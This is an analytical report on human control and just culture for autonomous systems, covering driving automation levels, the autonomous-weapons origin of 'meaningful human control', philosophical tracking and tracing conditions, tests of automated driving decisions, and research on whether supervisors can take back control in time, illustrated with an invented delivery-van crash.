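# Human control and just culture as requirements for autonomous systems

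## Why autonomous systems raise questions of control and blame

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task for some time without a person directing each action. Examples include automated cars, aircraft autopilots, hospital drug pumps and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer largely by themselves). People still design these machines, decide where to use them and usually watch them while they run. Because the machines sometimes fail and hurt someone, engineers, lawyers and philosophers have come to ask the organisations that use them to maintain human control and a just culture. Human control requires that people can shape what the machine does, rather than merely be present while it runs. In a just culture, an organisation does not punish honest errors, so that people report them and others can learn, but it does not tolerate gross negligence or deliberate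 harm.

### Two questions after a crash

In an invented case, a company runs automated delivery vans in a city. Each van carries a supervisor who does not drive but watches the road and brakes if the van is about to do something dangerous. One evening a man steps out from behind a parked lorry. The van's software detects him, then misclassifies him as part of the lorry, and the van carries on at 40 km/h. The supervisor has two seconds from the moment anyone could have noticed the mistake, and the van covers about 22 metres in that time. She brakes too late, and the van breaks the man's hip.

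Four weeks earlier, another of the company's vans had made the same mistake. The supervisor in that van happened to brake in time, and he reported the fault. An engineer logged it, but the company left the vans on the road and told none of the other supervisors.

The crash raises the safety question of how to prevent another. The company could correct the software, park the vans until it has done so, warn the supervisors, and find out why a report of the fault led to nothing. The crash also raises the ethical questions of whom it is fair to blame and what others owe the injured man.

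These questions have different answers, though people usually treat them as one after a real accident. If the company fires the supervisor, it has blamed someone, but the same software is still running in every other van. Correcting the software overnight would probably prevent the next crash, but the man in hospital would still have no explanation, apology or money. And if the supervisor was looking at her phone, she did something wrong, even though an attentive person might also have hit him.

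The two questions also interfere with each other. To prevent the next crash, the company needs the supervisor to explain what she saw, when she understood it, and whether she had learned from weeks of false alarms to wait a moment before braking. Only she can provide that account, but if a prosecutor can use it against her, any competent lawyer will advise her to keep it short. The injured man also loses, since he presumably wants to know what happened.

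### What "autonomous" means in practice

Autonomous systems usually still involve people. Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues reviewed projects at sea, in the air, on rails and on roads in *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, and they stress that autonomy need not mean the absence of people. A ship's degree of autonomy can depend on where it is. During one voyage, a captain or a remote control centre may handle it closely in the traffic outside a harbour, while computers steer it in open water.

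*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes a spectrum of autonomy. Writers tend to call a machine "automatic" if it responds mechanically to simple inputs, "automated" if it follows more complex rules, and "autonomous" if it has some ability to learn, but many machines fall in between. A single machine can also sit at several points on the spectrum at once. Some precision-guided munitions move and trigger by themselves, although people choose the target. One Samsung sentry gun picks out targets with motion detectors, but its trigger is not autonomous.

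SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sets out the best-known scale of driving automation, avoids the word "autonomous" because even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands, and so are not self-governing. It also cautions against the word "control", which lawyers and control engineers use for different things. Saying that a driver "does not have control" of an automated car may wrongly imply that no human has any authority over it. The different meanings matter after a crash. The supervisor in the van had control in the sense that she could stop it with her foot, but people would still argue about whether she had the kind of control that makes the crash her fault.

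Driverless vehicles still involve people, including the remote assistants who support them from a distance. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium for automated vehicle safety, published voluntary guidance in August 2026 on how to train and assess these assistants. The guidance covers refresher training, the assistants' well-being, and the design of their screens and controls.

### From driving to supervising

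Automation changes the person's job. Someone who steers a car gets constant feedback from the steering, whereas someone who supervises a self-steering car has long stretches with nothing to do and then, with little notice, a great deal to do. The supervisor has to maintain situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next) without performing the task. She may also have to divide her attention among several vehicles. Hoem and colleagues expect that people who oversee unmanned ships from land will probably step in where needed rather than watch one vessel continuously.

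SAE's six levels describe this change step by step for cars. Each level specifies which driving tasks the machine does and which the person does while a given feature is switched on.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | At most warns, or intervenes for a moment in an emergency | All the driving |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or manages speed, but not both | The rest of the driving, and supervises |
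| 2, partial driving automation | Steers and manages speed | Watches the road, supervises, takes over at once when necessary |
| 3, conditional driving automation | All the driving, under limited conditions; signals when a person must take over | Need not supervise, but must be ready to respond |
| 4, high driving automation | All the driving, under limited conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if something fails | Nothing; may be a passenger or absent |
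| 5, full driving automation | All the driving, wherever a typical driver could manage | Nothing |

The driver's role is awkward at the middle levels of driving automation. A Level 2 driver must supervise the whole time, even though the car does most of the visible work. A Level 3 driver may stop supervising but must respond in time when the system signals. That driver must also notice an obvious mechanical failure, such as broken suspension, even if the system does not signal it.

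The levels describe what the manufacturer intends, not what anyone does or can do. SAE International is explicit that a driver who fails to watch the road still has the role of driver. A Level 3 driver who has fallen asleep is still the person who is supposed to take over. A test car designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 even if a test driver has to sit in it and intervene. The van in the invented case would therefore probably count as Level 4, a label for vehicles that nobody needs to supervise, even though the whole job of the woman inside was to supervise it.

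SAE also notes that its division of roles is technical and not legal, but in practice the law tends to follow the levels. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) says that manufacturers are liable from Level 3 up, and gives this as a main reason why carmakers hesitate to go that far. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class. High cost and weak demand matter too. "Level 2+" is spreading instead. In some markets it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, but they remain responsible for what the car does. People who use automation in private cars will therefore have to supervise it for a while. *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the levels in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that no system had reached Level 5 by early 2026.

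In October 2025, a Changan car in driver-assist mode hit a broken-down trailer on an expressway in Jiangxi, China, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and the car had failed to detect the trailer. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that the official investigation named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the primary causes. That may well be right about the driver, but it does not explain why the car missed a stationary trailer. City News Service adds that Chinese carmakers often escaped blame by arguing that their features only assisted the driver and that the driver had not paid attention. New mandatory standards will put some legal responsibility on carmakers at Levels 3 and 4.

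### Where the demand for human control came from

The term "meaningful human control", which now dominates this subject, comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets by themselves. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates one may not know what it will strike, when, or where.

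In 2010 a group of experts in Berlin warned that people were losing control over the use of lethal force. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". British ministers promised that weapons would always remain under human control. The British campaign group Article 36 was not reassured. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) cited a Ministry of Defence paper that called it "only a small technical step" for an unmanned aircraft to fire based on data from its own sensors. Somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, so a promise of "human control" excludes almost nothing. Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful control over each attack, with three minimum conditions. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects.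 A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

All three are needed. The supervisor in the van was close to having accountability without information, since she would answer for a fault nobody had told her about. Article 36 (2015) later made the point more simply, saying that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to. Firlej and Taeihagh report that American officials drew a different conclusion from nearly the same example. In the American view, an operator who approves strikes by reflex controls the weapon but exercises little judgment, so "judgment" is a better word than "control", and a well-designed automatic system may even support it.

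*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, confirms that Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and shows how much it leaves undefined. "Meaningful" might refer to whether a person has enough time to intervene. Some people think control requires an operator who makes every critical decision, while others think a reliable and predictable design is enough. The standard could also be set too high. The analyst Paul Scharre observed that many existing weapons that nobody objects to would fail minimum standards experts had proposed that year. Diplomats have not settled the matter. In November 2026 the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to spend two years drawing up an instrument on autonomous weapons, but they gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to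 Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Meanwhile the phrase had moved into transport. Hoem and colleagues openly borrow it from the weapons debate, along with the underlying worry about a responsibility gap, where no one seems to meet the conditions for being held responsible for a harm. Philosophers have since defined the phrase more exactly, by whether a system responds to the right human reasons (tracking) and whether its behaviour leads back to someone who understands the system and their own responsibility for it (tracing). The idea doesn't fit transport perfectly because, as Firlej and Taeihagh note, people look forward to removing the human from cars but fear doing so with weapons.

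The other source of the demand is human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, which has a more practical concern. Hoem and colleagues cite figures of 50 to 100 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours for large American drones, compared with one for aircraft with a pilot on board. They attribute much of the difference to poor attention to human factors, such as badly designed displays and controls in the ground stations. The drones were also less mature, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the displays. Still, the mishaps occurred even though human pilots were formally in control of the drones the whole time.

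### Where just culture came from

Just culture developed separately, in safety science. Inquiries into the large industrial accidents of the 1970s and 1980s, among them Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, repeatedly found causes beyond the operator error that was suspected at first. These included poor procedures, ignored warnings and managers who put production first. After Chernobyl, an international group of nuclear experts introduced the term "safety culture" for the attitudes and habits that limit such problems.

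In his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, the psychologist James Reason argued that a plant with many layers of protection rarely has an accident, so its managers have few accidents to learn from and can easily assume the plant is safe. They need to hear about small errors and near misses, but the people who know about these are mostly the people who made them, and they will keep quiet if they are punished for reporting. A reporting culture therefore depends on trust, which in turn depends on a just culture. Reason still saw a place for blame, because people would distrust an organisation that excused recklessness about as much as one that punished slips.

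Aviation was already doing something similar. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report errors and hazards confidentially to NASA instead of to the aviation authority that regulates them. Hoem and colleagues list learning from small incidents as one reason commercial flying became so safe, along with stepwise automation, human factors research and tight control from the ground. In 2001, David Marx brought the idea of a just culture into American health care.

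### How the two might depend on each other

Few people who write about human control or just culture write about both. This report tests the claim that each requirement serves both safety and ethics, and that each is weaker without the other.

The van example shows why one might think human control and a just culture are both needed. If the company insists on human control but has no just culture, it can name the supervisor as the person in control and blame her after the crash. Other supervisors then stop reporting their own close calls, so the company never learns that two seconds is too short. If the company has a just culture but no real human control, it treats the supervisor decently and welcomes reports, but still gives the next supervisor only two seconds.

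An autonomous system can lack both human control and a just culture. Hoem and colleagues describe how a small test version of a Norwegian passenger ferry ran into the harbour after its positioning system failed. According to the project, a person was in the loop and could intervene from a remote control centre. But at the start of 2021, nobody had built the centre or settled who would operate the ferry in an emergency. Nobody was systematically recording failures either, and the maritime authority did not require it.

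None of this proves the claim, and parts of it are open to serious doubt. Protecting people who report errors might produce more reports without reducing accidents. A just culture might also protect a company that knew about a fault and kept its vans on the road, even though that is not an honest mistake. And if machines become better drivers than the people who watch them, a rule that keeps a person in control could cause deaths, unless control can mean something other than being ready to brake.

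## What counts as human control

People use "control" for at least four different arrangements, and a system can have one without the others. One is keeping a person ready to brake. A machine that drove better than people would be safer without that, but the same reasoning does not necessarily apply to the other arrangements.

### Four meanings of control

The most familiar form of human control is hands-on operation, in which a person steers, brakes or cuts and the machine follows that person's movements. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. Surgical robots usually copy the movements of a surgeon who can override them at any moment, so there is little doubt about who is in control.

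Human oversight requires less of the person, who monitors the system and can intervene in it or stop it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them during use. "High-risk" is the Act's category for AI that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output, and stop the system. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

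Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, use three degrees of human oversight from the European Commission's ethics guidelines. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision the system makes. A human "on the loop" can intervene while the system is being designed and monitors it afterwards. A human "in command" only decides when and how to use the system.

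Control by design happens before the system runs. A company can cap its vans at 20 km/h near schools, or build them so that they will not leave the depot in fog. Calvert recounts that, in the weapons debate, Amoroso and Tamburrini call this "boxed autonomy" because a person confines the system to set limits in advance. This control doesn't depend on anyone's reaction time, which is a large advantage over the supervisor with two seconds to brake, but the limits only cover situations that somebody thought of.

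Meaningful human control is a standard for judging mixtures of the other three, operation, oversight and design. A mixture meets the standard if the system tracks human reasons and its behaviour traces back to people who can answer for it. Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that there is still no universally accepted definition. The most developed account comes from the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

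### From free will to machines

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that being in the loop is not enough for control. A person may influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally, or she may have too little information or too few options. Even someone whose actions make a difference to the outcome may be unable to respond well under the circumstances, or may not know what the machine can do. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity to hold someone responsible. A government that declares an operator responsible without giving her these treats her unfairly and will probably have trouble in court.

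One account of what counts as sufficient human control draws on the philosophy of free will, specifically the theory of "guidance control" that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. The theory describes the kind of control that makes someone responsible for an ordinary action. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, meaning that they think people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary causes. This matters for machines because, if responsibility depended on a special human power to escape causation, handing any decision to a machine would by itself make responsibility disappear.

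Guidance control has two conditions. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons. If there were a strong reason to act differently, the person would recognise it and act on it in a wide enough range of circumstances. Someone with severe agoraphobia may know that he ought to go out and help a person lying in the street, but be unable to go. His decision process does not respond to the reason, so he is not responsible in the way a lazy neighbour would be.

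The second condition is that the process must be the person's own. She must have taken responsibility for it, which means believing, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for the effects. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly chosen a random process, so she remains responsible for the result. Someone who acts after being brainwashed has reason to disown the process.

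Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to everything people act through. When a company delivers parcels by automated van, the process that decides whether to stop for a pedestrian includes cameras, software, a supervisor, and the managers who decided to send the van out. The tracking condition comes from asking whether this whole process responds to reasons, and the tracing condition comes from asking whose process it is.

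### The tracking condition

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. On his view, a person knows that it is raining only if her belief follows the facts, so that she would believe it if it were raining and would not believe it if it weren't. A true belief is not enough for knowledge, because it can be true by luck.

Machines can be right by luck too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, seemingly without fail. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background and the husky pictures had none, and the classifier was detecting the snow. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Because its record looked excellent, the problem could be found only by asking what the classifier would do in different circumstances.

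Tracking requires an autonomous system to register the morally relevant facts and to change its behaviour with the reasons those facts give people. In the invented crash, the van failed the first requirement because it mistook a man for part of a lorry. A van that recognised him but drove on because its software put too much weight on the delivery schedule would fail the second. The system must be demonstrably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate a person from the result. It need not be perfect, but people have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

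The reasons a system responds to do not have to be its operator's. If a drunk owner wants his car to do 150 km/h through a village and the car will not go that fast, it can still be under meaningful human control, because it responds to the reasons of legislators and designers. The reasons do not have to be good either. Meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be good, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system under such control may pursue wrong goals.

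### The tracing condition

A drunk driver who hits someone may be too impaired to make decisions at that moment. We still hold him responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

This idea is ordinarily applied to one person over time. An autonomous system involves many people, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have to trace responsibility from one person to another. Their example is a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system. In a split-second emergency, the pilot should normally defer to the system, but he should sometimes overrule it. He therefore has a duty to check before the flight, or have someone else check, that the system will let him do what he should. If he skips a check he could have made and the system later prevents him from avoiding a collision,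 responsibility traces back to the skipped check.

The person in control can check only so much and has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If that person, through no fault of their own, does not meet the conditions for being held responsible, responsibility may lie with someone involved earlier, perhaps designers who did not understand their own system. The designers also have a duty to give the person in control a system they can check.

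The tracing condition follows from this. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

### Two cars

Suppose a man sits with his hands on the wheel while his car steers and manages its speed. He is nominally overseeing the car and can take over whenever he likes. He believes it will brake for any obstacle, but it often misses stationary ones. The car and driver together fail the tracking condition because a stopped trailer in the lane is a very strong reason to brake, yet the car does not respond to it and the man does not know he needs to step in.

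He doesn't satisfy the tracing condition either, since he does not understand the system. An engineer at the carmaker might satisfy it, in which case at least part of the responsibility for a crash would trace to the carmaker. If the man had ignored clear instructions, he would bear some of the responsibility, much as the drunk driver does. Often, though, nobody has given him clear instructions. In a focus group around 2020, 11 Dutch driving examiners said that no one was, or felt, responsible for making sure that drivers understood the assistance features in the cars they bought.

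Another example is a driverless car with nobody in it and nobody steering it remotely. It slows near a school because its designers and the local council want it to, and it pulls over when the rain gets too heavy for its sensors. Supervisors in a control centre know which situations it handles badly and can keep it out of them. A chief engineer understands the system and knows that she will have to answer for it. If tests bear all this out, the empty car meets both conditions, unlike the car with the driver.

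This is the most useful result of the account, but it rests on a rather lenient tracing condition, which requires only that at least one person understand the system and feel responsible for it. The van company's engineer, who logged the earlier fault, may well have met that condition, yet he apparently could not take the vans off the road. A person who understands a fault but has no authority to act on it can be questioned afterwards, but does not give anyone much control.

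### Making the account usable

*Meaningful Human Control* (Cavalcante Siebert et al., 2023) addresses this weakness by turning the two conditions into four properties that developers can aim for. First, developers should state explicitly in which morally loaded situations the system ought to operate. For the vans, they would decide in advance whether to allow driving past parked lorries on streets full of pedestrians. Second, the people and the machine should have compatible representations of the task and of each other, so that the supervisor can tell, for instance, how the van has classified an object. Third, a person's responsibility should match that person's ability and authority to control the system. Fourth, there should be explicit links between what the machine does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The van company violates the third property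 twice, because its supervisor is responsible but has too little ability to control the van, and its engineer understands the system but has too little authority over it.

Calvert looked for principles that would hold in any field by comparing work on weapons, automated driving and health care with related ideas such as certification. His first principle distinguishes distal from proximal control. Distal controllers, such as regulators, designers and society at large, have general, long-term reasons that explain why a system follows a certain strategy. Proximal controllers, such as a driver, have reasons that concern how the system carries out that strategy. Calvert criticizes one recent framework for autonomous weapons for looking only at the operator, which misses most of the people who shape the system. He also stresses that distal controllers should keep adjusting the system after it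 enters service.

Calvert and his colleagues developed a more concrete tool, a method for scoring tracing in automated cars. The evaluator gives each person involved a score of up to 5 on four points: whether they exert operational control, how involved they are, how well they understand the system, and how well they understand their moral responsibility for it. The method takes the best score on each point, and the lowest of these four is the result. When the researchers tried it on a car that switches between human and automated driving, the best scores were 5 for operational control, 4 for involvement, and 2 for each kind of understanding, so the result was 2.

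The scores are subjective. The method also takes the best score on each point separately, so a car can score well if an engineer has the understanding and a driver has the sense of responsibility, even though the tracing condition requires one person to have both.

### Can anyone measure tracking?

Critics could fairly call the tracking condition too vague to test, because engineers have no direct way to measure whether a system is "responsive to the relevant human moral reasons." Two recent papers from Delft try to measure it, both using a situation that a Tesla met on a real road. The car was behind a slow cyclist, with no oncoming traffic, on a road where solid lines prohibited overtaking. The Tesla stayed behind the cyclist, while a human driver overtook.

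Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, simulated four manoeuvres: passing with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. They scored each one from the point of view of three people. The policymaker's score falls as the car strays over the centre line. The driver's falls the longer the car is stuck. The cyclist's falls when the car comes too close, and also when it follows for too long. Each score lies between 0 and 1 at every moment, and the method averages it over the whole manoeuvre. The total is

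*S = B × (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃)*

where *S₁*, *S₂* and *S₃* are the three people's scores, the weights *w* express how much each person counts, and *B* is a balance factor that equals 1 when the weights are equal and falls to 0 when anyone's weight is zero.

With equal weights, passing with the smallest gap ranked first and staying behind ranked last. This ranking is questionable, since the paper itself describes the top manoeuvre as showing limited concern for the cyclist. The averaging probably explains much of the result. Under the formula, a car that passes one metre closer than the cyclist's safety distance loses only about 0.18 points, and only while it is that close, whereas a car that follows loses points for as long as it stays behind. A cyclist might reasonably give more weight to one frightening second. The balance factor can't change which manoeuvre ranks first, because it multiplies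 all four scores by the same number.

The second paper, *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026), tests AI models that take in images and text and recommend what a car should do. These models also explain their recommendations, but the explanations may be made up afterwards. So the researchers varied the reasons they gave the models and checked whether the decisions changed. They gave three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a picture of the road and a description of the traffic, and asked each to choose between following the cyclist and overtaking. In some runs they added a list of 13 kinds of human reasons, such as safety, legality, comfort and fairness, drawn from interviews with experts on automated vehicles. Most of those experts thought the car should overtake.

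The models never overtook without the list. With the list, the largest model overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when the researchers also told it to reason step by step. The smallest model never overtook without instructions to reason step by step, and did so in at most 11 of 30 runs with them.

The researchers then added an oncoming car to the scene and varied the details for the largest model. A statistical model fitted to the results gives a 12.4% chance of overtaking in the baseline case, where the oncoming car is 1.7 seconds from a collision.

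| Change from the baseline | Predicted chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| 8.5 seconds to a collision instead of 1.7 | 74.3% |
| Another vehicle waiting behind | 34.9% |
| A passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist instead of 12 | 11.9% |
| An instruction to explain the decision in a few sentences | 0.2% |

The safety margin had the effect one would hope for, but the other results are less reassuring. Time spent behind the cyclist is a large part of the case for overtaking, yet it made no detectable difference, and a passenger's hurry made the model more cautious. Asking for a short explanation nearly eliminated overtaking, although the length of an explanation has no bearing on whether to pass a cyclist. This is much like an image classifier identifying wolves by the snow behind them. A short answer may leave the model less room to weigh the reasons,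 which would make the effect less arbitrary, but a carmaker could not rely on such a model either way. Newer models, which the study excluded because of cost and limited access, might do better.

The tracking condition is only partly testable. A test can show that a system fails to respond to a reason someone has written down, but not that the list of reasons is complete.

### Whose reasons count

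A test also cannot settle whose reasons should take priority. When Suryana and colleagues varied the weight given to each party's reasons in the 2025 simulation, the best manoeuvre changed, sometimes abruptly after a small adjustment. It was to stay behind the cyclist when the policymaker's reasons had the most weight, and to pass wide when the cyclist's did. Suryana and colleagues do not say which weights are right.

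Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open which reasons count. Their definition requires only that the reasons be human and relevant, and they accept that people who disagree about values will also disagree about whether a given system is under meaningful human control. This choice is defensible because no definition could settle whether legality matters more than a cyclist's comfort, and building an answer into the definition would hide a political choice inside a technical term.

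That seems right, but a company could abuse it by looking at what its car already does, picking the reasons that fit, and announcing that the car tracks them. Regulators could protect against this by publishing the reasons and their order of priority for a type of vehicle before the test. Manufacturers would then have to show that their cars respond to those reasons. This is close to the first of Cavalcante Siebert's four properties, except that the developer no longer chooses alone.

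### Control as the ability to avoid accidents

In safety research, *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) defines meaningful human control as the ability of a system, including its people, technology and organisation, to be controlled by humans so as to avoid accidents, subject to human abilities and limitations. The definition covers accidents that affect health, safety, security or the environment.

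The last part of the definition is the most important. It means that people don't control an arrangement that only works if an operator stays alert through hours of boredom or reads forty alarms at once, even if the manual puts them in control. Johnsen and Park therefore prefer meaningful control to the AI Act's concept of human oversight. In their view, oversight focuses on whether people can monitor and intervene, while meaningful control also covers how the organisation designs the work, staffs it and learns from accidents.

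They rank the remedies by a standard list from occupational safety, which runs from best to worst: eliminating the hazard, substituting something safer, adding engineering such as better alarms and displays, using procedures and training, and providing protective equipment. On this ranking, keeping the vans off streets where they misclassify people is among the strongest things the company could do, while telling the van supervisors to concentrate harder is among the weaker.

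Designers also have to find out what operators really do. In one project that Johnsen and Park cite, the designers of a new ship's bridge interviewed and observed crews, tracked their eye movements and tested prototypes in simulators. The bridge won safety and design awards, and its users liked it. These results are encouraging, but they aren't evidence that the bridge reduced accidents.

A system can meet the philosophers' definition of human control but not Johnsen and Park's human factors definition, or the reverse. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes the purpose of the concept as avoiding responsibility gaps. Johnsen and Park's definition does not mention responsibility, so a chemical plant that people can reliably keep from exploding would satisfy it even if nobody could say who was answerable. A car whose chief engineer accepts full responsibility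 might meet the philosophers' tracing condition even if its displays are so confusing that its drivers keep crashing. The human factors definition is the better guide to the safety question of what an operator can do, and the philosophical one is the better guide to the ethical question of who should answer for the result, so this subject needs both.

### Control from a distance

Many people will still feel that a council that sets a speed limit, or an engineer who wrote some code two years ago, is not controlling the car. People disagree in the same way about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that O'Connell and Asaro want a human operator to decide on each attack close to the time it happens, while Roorda thinks that proper planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures is enough. Liu and Xu side with the stricter view for the riskiest uses, such as surgical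 robots and autonomous weapons, where they say AI may only support a human, who makes the final decision.

Mary Cummings, whose argument Calvert discusses, would rather have people certify a system before its use than intervene during it, because people make mistakes when they work with automation and machines outperform them at various tasks. Calvert answers that certification is itself a form of human control, since the certifier is a person with a traceable role. That is fair, but it shows how broadly "control" can be defined, since counting every past human decision as control would mean that nothing people build is ever out of control.

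A reasonable limit is that distant people control a system only if they can still change what it does when they learn something new. The van company's managers had this control for four weeks, because they had a report of the fault and could have parked every van with one instruction. They had far more control than the supervisor had in her two seconds, but they did not use it. Distant control depends on reports from the people close to the machine, so it weakens quickly if they are afraid to say what they see.

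The hardest cases are those where no message gets through. Albrecht and colleagues argue that meaningful human control is not viable in some maritime uses. Water absorbs radio waves, so radio is generally useless for reaching an underwater vehicle. A cable limits the vehicle's range, and sound signals arrive after a long delay. An operator on shore therefore cannot supervise or correct each decision.

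Albrecht and colleagues also argue more generally that control is meaningful only if an operator is closely involved in the system's decisions and has the expertise to judge them. But companies automate a task largely to remove the human from it, for speed or safety. If they then have an operator approve each decision, either he slows the system down and the benefit is lost, or he keeps up by approving decisions he has not properly assessed. Even an expert with enough time may defer to the machine against his better judgment. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that meaningful control is incompatible with the highest levels of autonomy.

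Much of this criticism does not apply to the 2018 account. Albrecht and colleagues assume that an operator must take part in every ethically important decision, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require. A vehicle that maps the seabed alone for a day could meet their conditions if its designers had designed it to respond to the right reasons, such as the need to keep away from divers and cables, and if someone who understood the vehicle had taken responsibility for sending it out.

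The communication problem remains, however. Tracking requires the vehicle to behave differently if the relevant human reasons are different, and those reasons can change during a mission. If a rescue operation begins nearby and everyone on shore now wants the vehicle out of the area, it will carry on mapping because the message cannot reach it. Its owners can reduce the problem by shortening missions, shrinking the permitted area, or having the vehicle surface every hour for instructions, but each of these measures gives up some of the autonomy that made the vehicle attractive.

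How much to give up depends on what the vehicle might do in the meantime. Albrecht and colleagues are more moderate on this than their title suggests. For weapons, where they think responsibility may be non-negotiable, they would rule out full autonomy and let AI only advise people or work alongside them. Where the risk is demonstrably low and the ethical stakes are ordinary, they would accept thorough testing and strict governance in place of an operator's control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could also accept that arrangement, provided that the vehicle responds to the reasons of the people who test and govern it, and they would then say that those people control it.

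## Whether people can take back control in time

Human oversight assumes that a person who has been watching a machine can act well when it fails. Psychologists have doubted this for more than forty years, and researchers have since tested it many times, mostly with drivers. They use the term "takeover" for the moment when a person resumes a task that automation was performing. Drivers usually begin a takeover within a few seconds of a warning, but on a fast road even that can be too long. They do worse when the machine fails without warning.

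### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) set out the classic argument for doubting that people can take back control in time. She was writing mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates everything he can and leaves them the tasks he could not work out how to automate. Operators are therefore left with only the hard parts of the job, often with little support.

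One difficulty in taking over by hand is that physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. He also takes over when something is wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once after hours of watching can't do this and has to decide on very little information.

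Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants make operators write readings in a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

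Even an alert operator may be unable to judge the machine's decisions. Companies often install automation because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, and for the same reasons a person cannot check its decisions in real time. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond anyone's control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators almost never get to practise on the job.

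The paper is mostly reasoning, and some of its claims, including those about skill loss, have less experimental support than its fame suggests. In a 1958 experiment by Ammons and colleagues, people learned to keep a model plane level and were tested again up to two years later. They had lost some skill but recovered it in about 15 minutes. A plant operator with a few hours to spare could relearn a skill that way, but a driver who has three seconds to take over could not. Haslbeck and Hoermann found in 2016 that short-haul pilots flew better by hand in a simulator than long-haul pilots, who land less often, but the two groups flew different types of aircraft.

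The half-hour limit doesn't carry over directly to cars either, because more happens on a road than on a quiet instrument panel. Some studies find that motivated drivers notice more when the car does the steering, presumably because they have attention to spare. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the earlier research on partial automation as mixed. So automation does not make every driver inattentive, but oversight has to work even when the driver is inattentive.

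### Seeing a hazard without acting on it

Looking at the road gives a driver only perception, the first level of situation awareness. She still has to understand what she sees and anticipate what will happen next. If a car that steers itself is approaching a broken-down trailer, for example, the driver has to see the trailer, understand that it is not moving, and realise that the car is not going to brake. She can fail at any of these points, and a camera that tracks her eyes can check only the first.

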